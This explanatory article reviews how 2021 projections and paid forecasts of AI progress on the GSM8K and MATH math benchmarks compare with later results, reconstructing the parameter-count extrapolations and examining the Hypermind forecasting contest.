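# How 2021 forecasts of progress on math word-problem benchmarks fared

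## The two benchmarks, the methods and how a forecast is judged

Language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to predict what comes next. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, so that they can compare scores from different years. Two math benchmarks appeared in 2021. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and MATH contains problems from high-school competitions. The papers that introduced them estimated that models of the existing kind would have to be absurdly large to do well, and paid forecasters expected slow gains on MATH. The best MATH score then rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in about sixteen months.

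It is hard to judge how badly those estimates missed, because a model's score depends partly on how people use it, and because a projection can fail in different ways from a forecast.

### GSM8K

OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 math word problems, in October 2021, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. A solution takes between 2 and 8 steps, mostly addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A typical problem asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. Four batches make 8 dozen, which is 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

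Contractors wrote the problems, sometimes from suggestions generated by GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. Other contractors then solved every problem, and the team fixed or discarded those on which the answers disagreed. A further check on a smaller subset found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. The team took this as its estimate of the share with serious errors, so scores much above 98% are not very meaningful.

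GPT-3 did poorly on these problems even after further training on the GSM8K training set. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists its 2021 score as 35%, or 55% with a second model to pick the best of many attempts. Both scores were achieved with a calculator that filled in the result whenever the model wrote a calculation in a set notation. OpenAI also gave some of the problems to a small sample of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%, compared with 55% for its best system.

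### MATH

MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American competitions such as the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5 relative to its subject, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may be easier than a level 5 problem in precalculus.

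In one of the easier examples, Tom has a red marble, a green marble, a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different groups of two marbles he can choose. He can take two yellow marbles, which is one group, or two marbles of different colours, which gives six more, so the answer is 7. The arithmetic is trivial, so the difficulty is in noticing that a pair of yellow marbles is a separate case.

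A program checks whether the model's final answer matches the reference answer, allowing for differences in format. For instance, it ignores spaces and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. It doesn't grade the reasoning, so a model can get credit for a right answer reached by a wrong argument. GSM8K also grades only the final answer.

The grader changed a little between 2021 and 2022. To grade Minerva, the Google model that scored 50.3%, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues used a symbolic algebra program that also recognises 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). This probably accounts for very little of the rise, because Hendrycks and colleagues thought their own rules already caught nearly all equivalent answers, and the model from which Google built Minerva scored only 8.8% in the Minerva team's own comparison.

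The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. The top score came from a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, with less than a hundredth of the parameters of the largest GPT-3, which scored 5.2%. The GPT-2 model had trained on extra mathematics and on the MATH training problems, while GPT-3 was given only a few examples in its prompt because OpenAI's interface did not allow the same training. The 2021 scores therefore do not compare model sizes under equal conditions. The best model solved only about 15% of level 1 problems and about 4% of level 5 problems.

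The same team tried the problems on people. Six university students each got 20 problems from the test set, one hour, and no calculator.

| Participant | Correct out of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8 | 40% |
| Ambivalent toward mathematics | 13 | 65% |
| Likes mathematics | 14 | 70% |
| Likes mathematics | 15 | 75% |
| Perfect score on the AMC 10, several times at the US olympiad | 18 | 90% |
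| Three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 | 90% |

People have relied on these numbers more than the evidence justifies. With only twenty problems, chance alone could move a score of 40% by some 20 points either way. The six students, two of them olympiad competitors, do not represent the public or even university students. The time limit and the ban on calculators also lowered scores, and the gold medallist lost points only through arithmetic slips. Hendrycks and colleagues called the comparison rough and said that experts could in theory score 100% given enough time. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) nevertheless used 90% as an approximation of expert level when charting progress on MATH. Models have since passed 90%. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved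 at 94.8% in January 2025. That is close to saturation, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates models.

### How the models got their answers

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts so that the model predicts its training text better. In 2021, people usually measured a model's size by how many parameters it had. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion, and PaLM, the Google model that Minerva was built on, had 540 billion.

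Finetuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task, which changes its parameters and makes it more specialized. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, finetuned GPT-3 models for 20 passes through the GSM8K training problems and their written solutions.

In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few examples with answers before a new problem, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way, showing it eight problems with their final answers but omitting the full solutions because they would have taken too much space.

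Continued pretraining is further training on a large body of general text from one field. To make Minerva, Lewkowycz and colleagues trained PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They sometimes call this step finetuning, although they did not train the model on the benchmark's own problems. Hendrycks and colleagues did something similar with GPT-2, training it on an extra 23 gigabytes of exercises, some from the teaching site Khan Academy and the rest from a computer algebra program.

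A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained these steps by changing only the prompt, so that its solved examples showed the working as well as the answer. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved examples gave only answers. When they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so it can use more computation on a longer problem.

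Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues call self-consistency, means sampling many solutions to the same problem and returning the most common final answer. If the samples end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the sum simply counts how many samples ended in $a$. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, four of which end in 9 while the other six end in six different numbers. The vote returns 9, even though the model was wrong more often than right. It works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually few ways to get it right, and it breaks down when a model keeps making the same mistake.

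A verifier is a second model trained to score candidate solutions. Cobbe and colleagues finetuned a model briefly on GSM8K and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On a test problem, the system again writes 100 solutions and returns the one the verifier scores highest. Unlike a majority vote, a verifier needs labelled data and its own training run.

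Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting are forms of elicitation, which means getting better answers from a trained model without retraining it, by changing the prompt, the number of samples or the way an answer is chosen. Because elicitation can raise an existing model's score, a forecaster who tracks only the size of new models will not anticipate these gains.

### What counts as a good forecast

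A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over the possible answers to a question that can be settled later. One question in the contest that Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up in August 2021 was what the best score on MATH would be as of 30 June 2022. The median of a forecast is the value with half the probability on each side. A 90% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result, usually with 5% of the probability below it and 5% above.

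A forecaster is well calibrated if, across many questions, their 90% intervals contain the result about 90% of the time. Suppose a forecast has a median of 20% and a 90% interval from 12% to 35%, and the result is 40%. That single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals still miss one time in ten. On four unrelated questions, such a forecaster would miss two or more only about 5% of the time, so two misses in four would be reason to suspect poor calibration. But forecasts of the same benchmark for successive years tend to miss together, so several of those misses may amount to one mistake.

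Counting misses also ignores their size, since results of 36% and 80% would both fall outside the invented interval. Scoring rules account for size by combining the whole forecast and the result into a single number. For yes-or-no questions, a common choice is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* explains that a perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

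The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. If someone believes that an event has probability $q$ but states $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

and this is smallest when $p = q$. With a true belief of 70%, an honest answer has an expected penalty of 0.21. Hedging at 50% costs 0.25, and claiming certainty costs 0.30. Platforms that pay forecasters, including Hypermind, which hosted the contest, typically tie the payment to a rule of this kind.

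A benchmark score is a number, so it needs a version of the rule for continuous quantities. One is the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\int \left(F(x) - \mathbb{1}(x \ge y)\right)^2 dx,$$

where $y$ is the result and $F(x)$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of $x$ or less. For someone who puts all the probability on a single value, the penalty is just the distance to the result: certainty about 20% costs 20 points if the answer turns out to be 40%. A forecaster with the same median who had put some weight on 40% would lose less.

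The statements about model size in the two 2021 papers belong to another category. They are conditional projections: they say what would happen if the current method stayed fixed. Both rest on log-linear extrapolation, which fits accuracy as a straight line in the logarithm of model size,

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \log_{10} N,$$

with $N$ the number of parameters, and then extends the line. Every tenfold increase in size adds the same $b$ points. If $b$ were 2, then going from 10% to 40% would take fifteen tenfold increases, a model a million billion times larger. This is how a shallow slope produced estimates of $10^{16}$ parameters for GSM8K and $10^{35}$ for MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues stated the assumption of a log-linear trend outright, and Cobbe and colleagues described their own extrapolation as naive.

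A projection of this kind would be wrong if much larger models built in the old way scored far from the line. A new method that reaches the same score with a smaller model does not refute it, because the projection assumed the old method. The contest's question, however, covered any method anyone might devise before the deadline, so a forecaster who simply extended the line was also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that nobody would find a better one.

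### Dates

- March 2021: Hendrycks and colleagues release MATH.
- August 2021: Steinhardt's group opens the forecasting contest, which takes entries until the end of September.
- October 2021: Cobbe and colleagues release GSM8K, after the contest has closed to new entries.
- January 2022: Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting.
- March 2022: Wang and colleagues publish majority voting over chains of thought.
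- 30 June 2022: Google announces its new model in a post by Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), *Minerva*, on the very day that the contest's first MATH question comes due.

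## Projections from model size: 10^16 parameters for GSM8K, 10^35 for MATH

Both projections take up only a sentence or two in papers mainly about other things. Assuming a log-linear trend, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to score 40% on MATH, a size they called impractical. Cobbe and colleagues made the same assumption and estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K after finetuning on the full training set, with one attempt at each problem.

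Cobbe and colleagues also considered training the largest GPT-3 on more problems without increasing its size. Accuracy did not follow a straight line as the amount of data grew, so they gave only a rough minimum. The model would probably need at least 100 times as many training problems, or about 750,000. This projection has held up better than the one based on model size.

The GSM8K figure is about 57,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, such a model would take up 20 million gigabytes. The MATH figure is 10^19 times the GSM8K figure.

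### Rebuilding the two numbers

Neither paper shows how it calculated its projection, but the published scores and the formula $\text{accuracy} = a + b \log_{10} N$ are enough to reproduce both numbers. The reconstruction below may differ slightly from the original calculations.

For MATH, the natural series to use is the four sizes of GPT-2, because all of them had the same extra mathematics and the same finetuning. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. The slope is therefore

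$$b = \frac{6.9 - 5.4}{\log_{10}(1.5/0.1)} = \frac{1.5}{1.18} \approx 1.28$$

points for every tenfold increase in size. The largest GPT-2 was 33.1 points short of 40%, and 33.1 divided by 1.28 is about 26. Twenty-six tenfold increases from 1.5 billion come to about $10^{35}$.

For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues report a score of 20.6% for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3. They show the 175-billion-parameter model's score only on a graph, at roughly 33% to 35%. Going from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters is about one and a half tenfold increases, so the score rises by 8.5 to 9.8 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 45 to 47 points needed to reach 80% takes another 4.6 to 5.6 tenfold increases, or a model with between $7 \times 10^{15}$ and $6 \times 10^{16}$ parameters. The published estimate of $10^{16}$ is within that range.

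The two projections differ by nineteen powers of ten mostly because scores rose faster with model size on GSM8K, where a tenfold increase added roughly seven times as many points as on MATH. The gaps to close were of similar size, about 33 points on MATH and 46 on GSM8K.

### How firm the numbers were

The MATH projection extends a trend measured over 1.2 orders of magnitude in model size by another 26, so small errors in the measured scores cause enormous errors in the projection. If the largest GPT-2 had scored 7.4% instead of 6.9%, the same arithmetic would give about $10^{28}$ parameters; a score of 6.4% would give about $10^{49}$. An error of half a point would be unsurprising, because a score near 7% on 5,000 test problems has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.4 points.

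If the chance errors in the smallest and largest models' scores are independent, a 95% range for the projected parameter count runs from about $10^{25}$ to $10^{79}$. This range is probably too wide, because both models took the same test, so an easy set of problems would have raised both scores. Rounding also affects the projection. The paper gives the smallest model's size as 0.1 billion parameters, and if the true figure were 0.12 billion, the projection would drop to about $10^{33}$.

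The four GPT-2 scores rise with model size (5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9%), and a least-squares line fitted to them reaches 40% near $10^{36}$ parameters. But the range of sizes is so narrow that four points on a curve would look about as straight.

The GPT-3 scores in the same paper fall below the line, which extends to 8.1% at 13 billion parameters and 9.5% at 175 billion. GPT-3 scored 5.6% at 13 billion after finetuning, and 5.2% at 175 billion without it. These scores do not refute the line, because GPT-3 was never trained on the extra mathematics. But the line was based on GPT-2 alone, and Hendrycks and colleagues had no comparable score from any larger model to check it against.

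A straight line also cannot fit every model size, because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The MATH line reaches 0% at about 6,000 parameters and eventually passes 100%. Real scores flatten near 100%. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that Gemma 3, a family of small models that anyone can download, scored 62.8% on GSM8K at 1 billion parameters, 89.2% at 4 billion, 94.4% at 12 billion and 95.9% at 27 billion.

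Straight lines were still a reasonable first guess at the time. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which plotted GPT-3's results on many tasks against a logarithmic axis, found that most of them looked reasonably linear. The usual alternative is an S-shaped curve, which the research organisation Epoch AI fits to benchmark scores in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*. A common version is a straight line in the log-odds,

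$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \log_{10} N,$$

where $p$ is the share of problems solved. Each tenfold increase in size then multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, and the curve bends upward while scores are low. Drawn through the same two GPT-2 scores, it reaches 40% at about $10^{19}$ parameters, sixteen powers of ten below the straight line. Between 5.4% and 6.9% the two curves are almost identical, so nobody could have chosen between them from the 2021 data.

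The GSM8K projection was much firmer than the one for MATH. It extrapolated over about five tenfold increases in model size from data covering one and a half. Fitting an S-shaped curve gives $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ parameters, close to the straight-line estimate. A chance error of 1.5 points in the largest model's score, typical for a test of 1,000 problems, changes the estimate by less than a factor of ten in either direction.

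Even $10^{15}$ parameters would have been thousands of times more than GPT-3 had, so both teams had good reason to say that enlarging their models was not a practical way to reach these scores. But the exponent of 35 had very little value as a measurement.

### Failed predictions or conditional ones

Some people treat the projections as predictions that failed. In a Bluesky thread, Kellogg (2025) compared the GSM8K paper's projection of 10 quadrillion parameters with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which had scored 89%. Gemma 3 outscored the projected model and was 2.5 million times smaller.

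Both papers can also be read as offering the numbers as an argument for new methods, and their wording supports this reading. Hendrycks and colleagues followed the $10^{35}$ figure directly with the conclusion that "we will need new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". Cobbe and colleagues wrote in their introduction that current trends implied an exorbitant parameter count for MATH, which "strongly motivates the search for methods with more favorable scaling laws". The rest of their paper presents one candidate, the verifier.

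The conditional reading is correct on the numbers, because both papers state the condition and nobody has met it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the sizes of the leading downloadable models in June 2026, and the largest has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 1/6,000 of $10^{16}$. Developers of the leading closed models mostly keep their sizes secret, but they are unlikely to have built anything close to $10^{16}$ parameters. Kellogg attributes the gap to better data, which also fits this reading, since the projections assumed that the data would stay the same.

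The closest test of plain scaling on MATH is PaLM before Google trained it further on mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested three sizes of the model with a few worked solutions in the prompt. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8%, close to the 10.2% given by extending the GPT-2 line to that size. The match is largely a coincidence, because the two smaller models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, scored 1.5% and 4.4%, far below the line. PaLM's scores rose more steeply with size than the line does, and the gain per tenfold increase in parameters grew from 3.4 points between the smaller two models to 4.7 points between the larger two. PaLM also learned the task from its prompt, whereas GPT-2 was finetuned, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

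Apart from the extrapolation, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that, if trends continued, strong performance on MATH would take "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs". Minerva, the first model discussed here to pass 40%, was an ordinary language model of the kind they had tested. It was larger and trained on far more mathematics, and it wrote out its steps, with the final answer chosen by a vote over many attempts. These count as new methods, and the vote is an algorithm of sorts, but "breakthroughs" suggests something harder to find. The paper was too pessimistic on this point, even though its parameter projection was conditional on the trend continuing.

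Neither paper estimated how soon a better method might arrive, or how likely that was. Readers who wanted a forecast needed that estimate most, and the figure of $10^{35}$ parameters could easily leave the impression that 40% accuracy on MATH was decades away.

### The models that passed the marks

On MATH, two sizes of Minerva passed 40% in June 2022. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 43.4% and the 540-billion-parameter version 50.3%. Both needed majority voting to pass 40%, over 256 and 64 attempts per problem respectively. With one attempt, they scored 27.6% and 33.6%. The smaller version was about 10^24 times smaller than the projected 10^35 parameters. On GSM8K, the largest Minerva scored 78.5% with voting, just short of 80%.

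In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) tried to pass 80% on GSM8K with the smallest model they could. They wrote that the smallest earlier model to do so had 34 billion parameters, but their own comparison includes a pair of 7-billion-parameter models that scored 84.7%.

Liu and colleagues first asked GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, to write variations on the GSM8K training problems, each with a solution in the form of a short Python program. A computer runs the program, so the small model never has to do the arithmetic. About a third of the problems contained irrelevant information, to make the model harder to distract. This produced 12.3 million problems and cost around $3,600. They removed problems that were too short or had no numbers, and programs that would not run, but did not check whether the answers were right.

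Finetuning on this collection raised the score of Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, from 44.6% to 68.2%. A version with 125 million parameters reached 63.1%, nearly twice the 2021 score of the largest GPT-3, which had 1,400 times as many parameters.

The last step added a verifier of the same size, which was trained on attempts at the original GSM8K training problems and picked one of 48 answers to each test problem. Together the two models scored 81.5%, compared with 77.4% for GPT-3.5, the source of almost all the training data.

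Cobbe and colleagues had guessed that GPT-3 would need at least 100 times more training problems to reach 80%. *TinyGSM* used about 1,600 times more. Its result is consistent with their guess but isn't a clean test of it, because the model was much smaller, the solutions were programs and a verifier chose the answers. In 2021, when contractors wrote the problems by hand, 750,000 of them might have seemed almost as far off as a giant model, but a research team was later able to buy more data for a few thousand dollars.

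By 2025 a small general-purpose model could pass both marks. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the 4-billion-parameter version scores 89.2% on GSM8K and 75.6% on MATH. The 1-billion-parameter version scores 48.0% on MATH, although it is smaller than the GPT-2 model that held the 2021 record of 6.9%. These are the developer's own figures. The team removed test problems from the training data but acknowledged some remaining risk of leakage.

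### Why parameter count is a poor yardstick

Model size is the only variable in the formula. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on everything else that affects a score, such as the training text, the finetuning and the form of the prompt. A slope measured on one family of models therefore applies only to that family and the way researchers used it.

The table below repeats the 2021 arithmetic for other model families, using the smallest and largest size in each. The PaLM scores come from Lewkowycz and colleagues. The scores for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, come from the comparison by Liu and colleagues. All the projected sizes are reconstructions.

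| Models | Mark | Points per tenfold increase | Size needed, straight line | Size needed, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 to 1.5 billion, finetuned | MATH, 40% | 1.3 | $10^{35}$ | $10^{19}$ |
| GPT-3, 13 to 175 billion, few-shot | MATH, 40% | 1.9 | $10^{29}$ | $10^{16}$ |
| PaLM, 8 to 540 billion, few-shot | MATH, 40% | 4.1 | $10^{19}$ | $4 \times 10^{13}$ |
| GPT-3, 6 to 175 billion, finetuned | GSM8K, 80% | 8.5 to 9.8 | $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ | $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ |
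| PaLM, 8 to 540 billion, few-shot | GSM8K, 80% | 29 | $3.5 \times 10^{12}$ | $2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion | GSM8K, 80% | 42 | $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ |

The estimated model size needed to reach the same score on GSM8K fell from about 10 quadrillion parameters to 250 billion within two years. The models in the table differ in several ways, so the table can't show which change mattered most. It does show that the $10^{16}$ estimate was specific to finetuned GPT-3 rather than a general requirement for grade-school math. The Llama 2 estimate was also out of date almost immediately, because other teams finetuned the 70-billion-parameter version on math and scored 82%.

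Scores can also change a great deal while the parameter count stays the same. After its general training, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 38.4% on GSM8K, only slightly better than GPT-3 in 2021. After instruction tuning, a further stage of training in which a model learns to answer requests, the same model scored 89.2%. This stage also rewarded Gemma 3 for correctly solving mathematics problems with known answers. The two tests may have used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

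Teacher models further complicate the parameter count. Gemma 3 learned partly by distillation, in which a small model trains to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next word. *TinyGSM* took whole problems and solutions from GPT-3.5. In both cases a larger model had to exist first, and the small model's total does not include its parameters. Kellogg similarly argues that so much training now relies on other language models that researchers could not have jumped straight to these results, however good their ideas. The Gemma 3 score therefore does not show that a 4-billion-parameter model could have reached 89% in 2021.

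Large models also changed in ways other than size. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI included problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets in GPT-4's training data. It therefore recommends treating the model's GSM8K score as something between ordinary few-shot prompting and finetuning for the benchmark. On a chart of score against size, GPT-4's result would reflect this training data as well as the extra parameters, whose number OpenAI did not publish.

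The term "parameter count" has also become less clear, because many of the largest models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each word. The 1.6-trillion-parameter model in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* uses 49 billion at a time. Either number could go into the formula, and they differ by a factor of more than 30.

Larger models still score higher when other things are roughly equal. The four sizes of Gemma 3 score 48.0%, 75.6%, 83.8% and 89.0% on MATH, from smallest to largest. But the 27-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, Gemma 2, scored 55.6%, which is 20 points lower than a Gemma 3 model with about a seventh as many parameters. It is therefore hard to predict a model's score from its size without also knowing when or how its developer trained it.

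### Forecasts of GSM8K

The projections gave model sizes without dates, so they do not show how fast people in 2021 expected progress to be. A forecast of the score on a particular date would show this, but no such forecast for GSM8K from 2021 is known, partly because Steinhardt's contest had already closed to new entries when GSM8K came out. His later post *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gives forecasts for MATH and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but not for GSM8K.

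Someone may have written down a guess about GSM8K scores in a blog comment or an internal document. Unless one turns up, the rise in those scores is no evidence of how well people forecast, and any evidence that they underestimated progress in mathematics has to come from MATH.

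## What paid forecasters and researchers predicted for MATH in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had helped create MATH, commissioned a contest to predict how fast AI would improve over the next four years. The forecasts are the best surviving record of what people expected of MATH before scores jumped. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%.

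It is less clear how much the forecasters were to blame for that miss. They earned little and had to use an awkward entry form, and AI researchers might not have done any better.

### The contest

Hypermind ran the contest, called Arising Intelligence, with funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. For each of four benchmarks, participants predicted the highest accuracy anyone would have credibly claimed for an AI system by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The rules excluded systems trained on the test problems. Two more questions were about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use.

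Participants entered a probability distribution for each date, and Hypermind combined the entries into one forecast. Steinhardt said there were 60 to 70 participants, but the leaderboard was longer. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, the forecaster Eli Lifland gives his 2022 rank as 70th out of 146. Perhaps many people answered only some of the questions.

Each of the six questions had $5,000 in prizes, for a total of $30,000. Hypermind split the money by year, from $3,000 for the 2022 results up to $12,000 for those of 2025. If the 2022 money was divided equally among the questions, the MATH forecast for that year had $500 in prizes, or about $8 per participant. Steinhardt's estimate was $20 per question, but he averaged over all four years.

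A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if people can enter them, and Hypermind's entry form did not accept every distribution. Participants also competed for a fixed prize pool, so explaining a good idea helped their rivals. Lifland complained at the time that the question pages contained very little reasoning. Steinhardt was curious how the forecasters had arrived at their numbers, but there is still no good record of how they did.

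### Predictions and results for MATH

| Date | Median forecast in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 30 June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 30 June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| 30 June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last two scores are minimums because a record can only stand or rise. The 69.6% came from an OpenAI model based on GPT-4, and Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) resolved at the same figure for June 2023. That question closed in June 2025, but its final resolution is still pending. Metaculus shows a median of 97.2% for the 2025 date, which is its users' forecast rather than a result. The 94.8% comes from Barnett's separate question, which resolved in January 2025.

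The contest medians for 2023 to 2025 come from a post Steinhardt wrote in August 2021, while the contest was still open, so the final medians may have differed slightly.

These forecasters must have expected large improvements in methods or training, rather than simply extending the trend line behind the $10^{35}$ projection. At GPT-2's slope of 1.28 points per tenfold increase in size, going from 6.9% to 12.7% within a year would have required a model more than 30,000 times larger. Reaching 52% would have required 35 tenfold increases.

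Their median forecasts look more like the early part of an S-shaped curve. The predicted odds of a right answer (the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved) grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 from each date to the next, roughly doubling every year. The actual odds rose almost fourteenfold by the first deadline, from a starting point at which the best model solved one problem in fourteen.

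The 2022 score of 50.3% came nearly three years earlier than the forecasters expected. A straight line between their medians for 2024 and 2025 reaches that score in about May 2025. In the August post, Steinhardt gave the range for June 2025 as roughly 40% to 60%, which puts the 2022 score in the middle of it.

### The effect of the deadline

Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the first question came due. Steinhardt says he was told this was a coincidence. On 29 June the published record was still about 7%, unchanged since MATH was released fifteen months earlier. PaLM's score of 8.8% was first published with the Minerva results.

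With a deadline one day earlier, the MATH result would have been 6.9%, almost six points below the median forecast of 12.7%, and readers might have concluded that the forecasters were slightly too optimistic about AI. The forecasters would probably also have had fewer misses. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside their 90% credible intervals, and perfectly calibrated forecasters would have only about a 5% chance of two or more misses in four. If the MATH interval included 6.9%, the earlier deadline would have left one miss. That would have been unremarkable, since even perfectly calibrated forecasters have a 34% chance of at least one miss in four.

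If Google had waited another week, the verdict on the 2022 forecast would have been different, but the forecast for June 2023 would still have been 49 points too low.

The coincidence shows that the outcome depended partly on when a company would choose to publish, since Google must have had the model before announcing it. For fifteen months nobody published a better score, and then one paper raised the record by 43 points. Someone who had foreseen this pattern would have expected either almost no change or a very large one, and would have thought a modest gain to 12.7% unlikely.

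### The other three benchmarks

MMLU, the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, also measures language models. The other two benchmarks measure computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a model can still classify small pictures correctly after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
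|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The forecasters underestimated progress in language models, but their two vision forecasts were quite good, and one of those was too high. Their error was larger on MATH than on MMLU. The best MMLU score in the summer of 2021 was 49.8%, and they expected it to rise by 7.3 points. It rose by 17.7, a bit more than twice as much. On MATH, the gain was more than seven times what they expected.

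Both language forecasts may have failed for the same reason, so the 5% figure makes the contest look somewhat worse than it was.

Adversarial CIFAR-10 (fourth row) was the only benchmark to fall short of its forecast, which made Steinhardt worry that AI was becoming more capable quickly but safer slowly. He may be right, but one benchmark that came in 3.8 points low, within the 90% interval, is weak evidence.

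### Calculators and code

MATH's creators intended it as a test without calculators and did not want to count scores from models that used a calculator or ran a program. A comment from early 2022 on Barnett's Metaculus question states this rule. The American competitions that supplied many of the problems have the same ban.

One of the dataset's creators later explained the reasoning. Answers on the AIME, one of the harder competitions, are whole numbers below 1,000, so a program can often try them all. Suppose the problem, invented here as an example, is to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, 5 when divided by 11, and 4 when divided by 13. A student needs some number theory to do this efficiently, but a three-line program can check 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches the answer, 654. Writing that program shows that a model can translate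 the question into code, which is useful but isn't the skill the competition tests. The same person had no objection to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams behind it allow them.

One objection to the rule was that a benchmark should measure what AI systems can do in practice, when they can use a calculator. That is a fair point about usefulness, and GSM8K allowed calculators from the start, with OpenAI's 2021 scores relying on one. But for judging the forecasts, keeping the definition fixed matters more than choosing the best one.

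The rule did not affect the June 2022 result, because Minerva used neither a calculator nor code, but it matters more for later dates. In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, about 15 points above the record from that June. If such scores count, the minimum for June 2024 in the table of MATH results rises from 69.6% to 84.3%. One reader pointed out that the text of the Metaculus question from July 2022 did not seem to exclude them.

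The OpenAI team behind the 69.6% result also had a system that scored about ten points higher by using a verifier to choose among many answers. Steinhardt did not count it because the team had trained it on data that the rules did not allow.

### Lifland, Samotsvety and Metaculus

Lifland, a strong forecaster who took part in the contest, also published his forecasts in 2021, so readers can check them individually. He ranked first on the overall leaderboard of INFER, another forecasting platform, and ninth on Metaculus's. He wrote in 2021 that MATH looked extremely challenging and that he doubted the crowd's numbers for 2025. On every question about the speed of progress, he expected it to be slower than the crowd did.

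In his 2022 review of the contest, Steinhardt reproduced a chart that he identified as Lifland's MATH forecast and wrote that the result was even more of an outlier for Lifland than for the crowd. Lifland replied that the chart was for a different question, but that his actual MATH forecast was not much better, and he called it "quite poor". He also corrected Steinhardt for calling him a superforecaster, though he noted that some people now use the word for anyone with a good general forecasting record.

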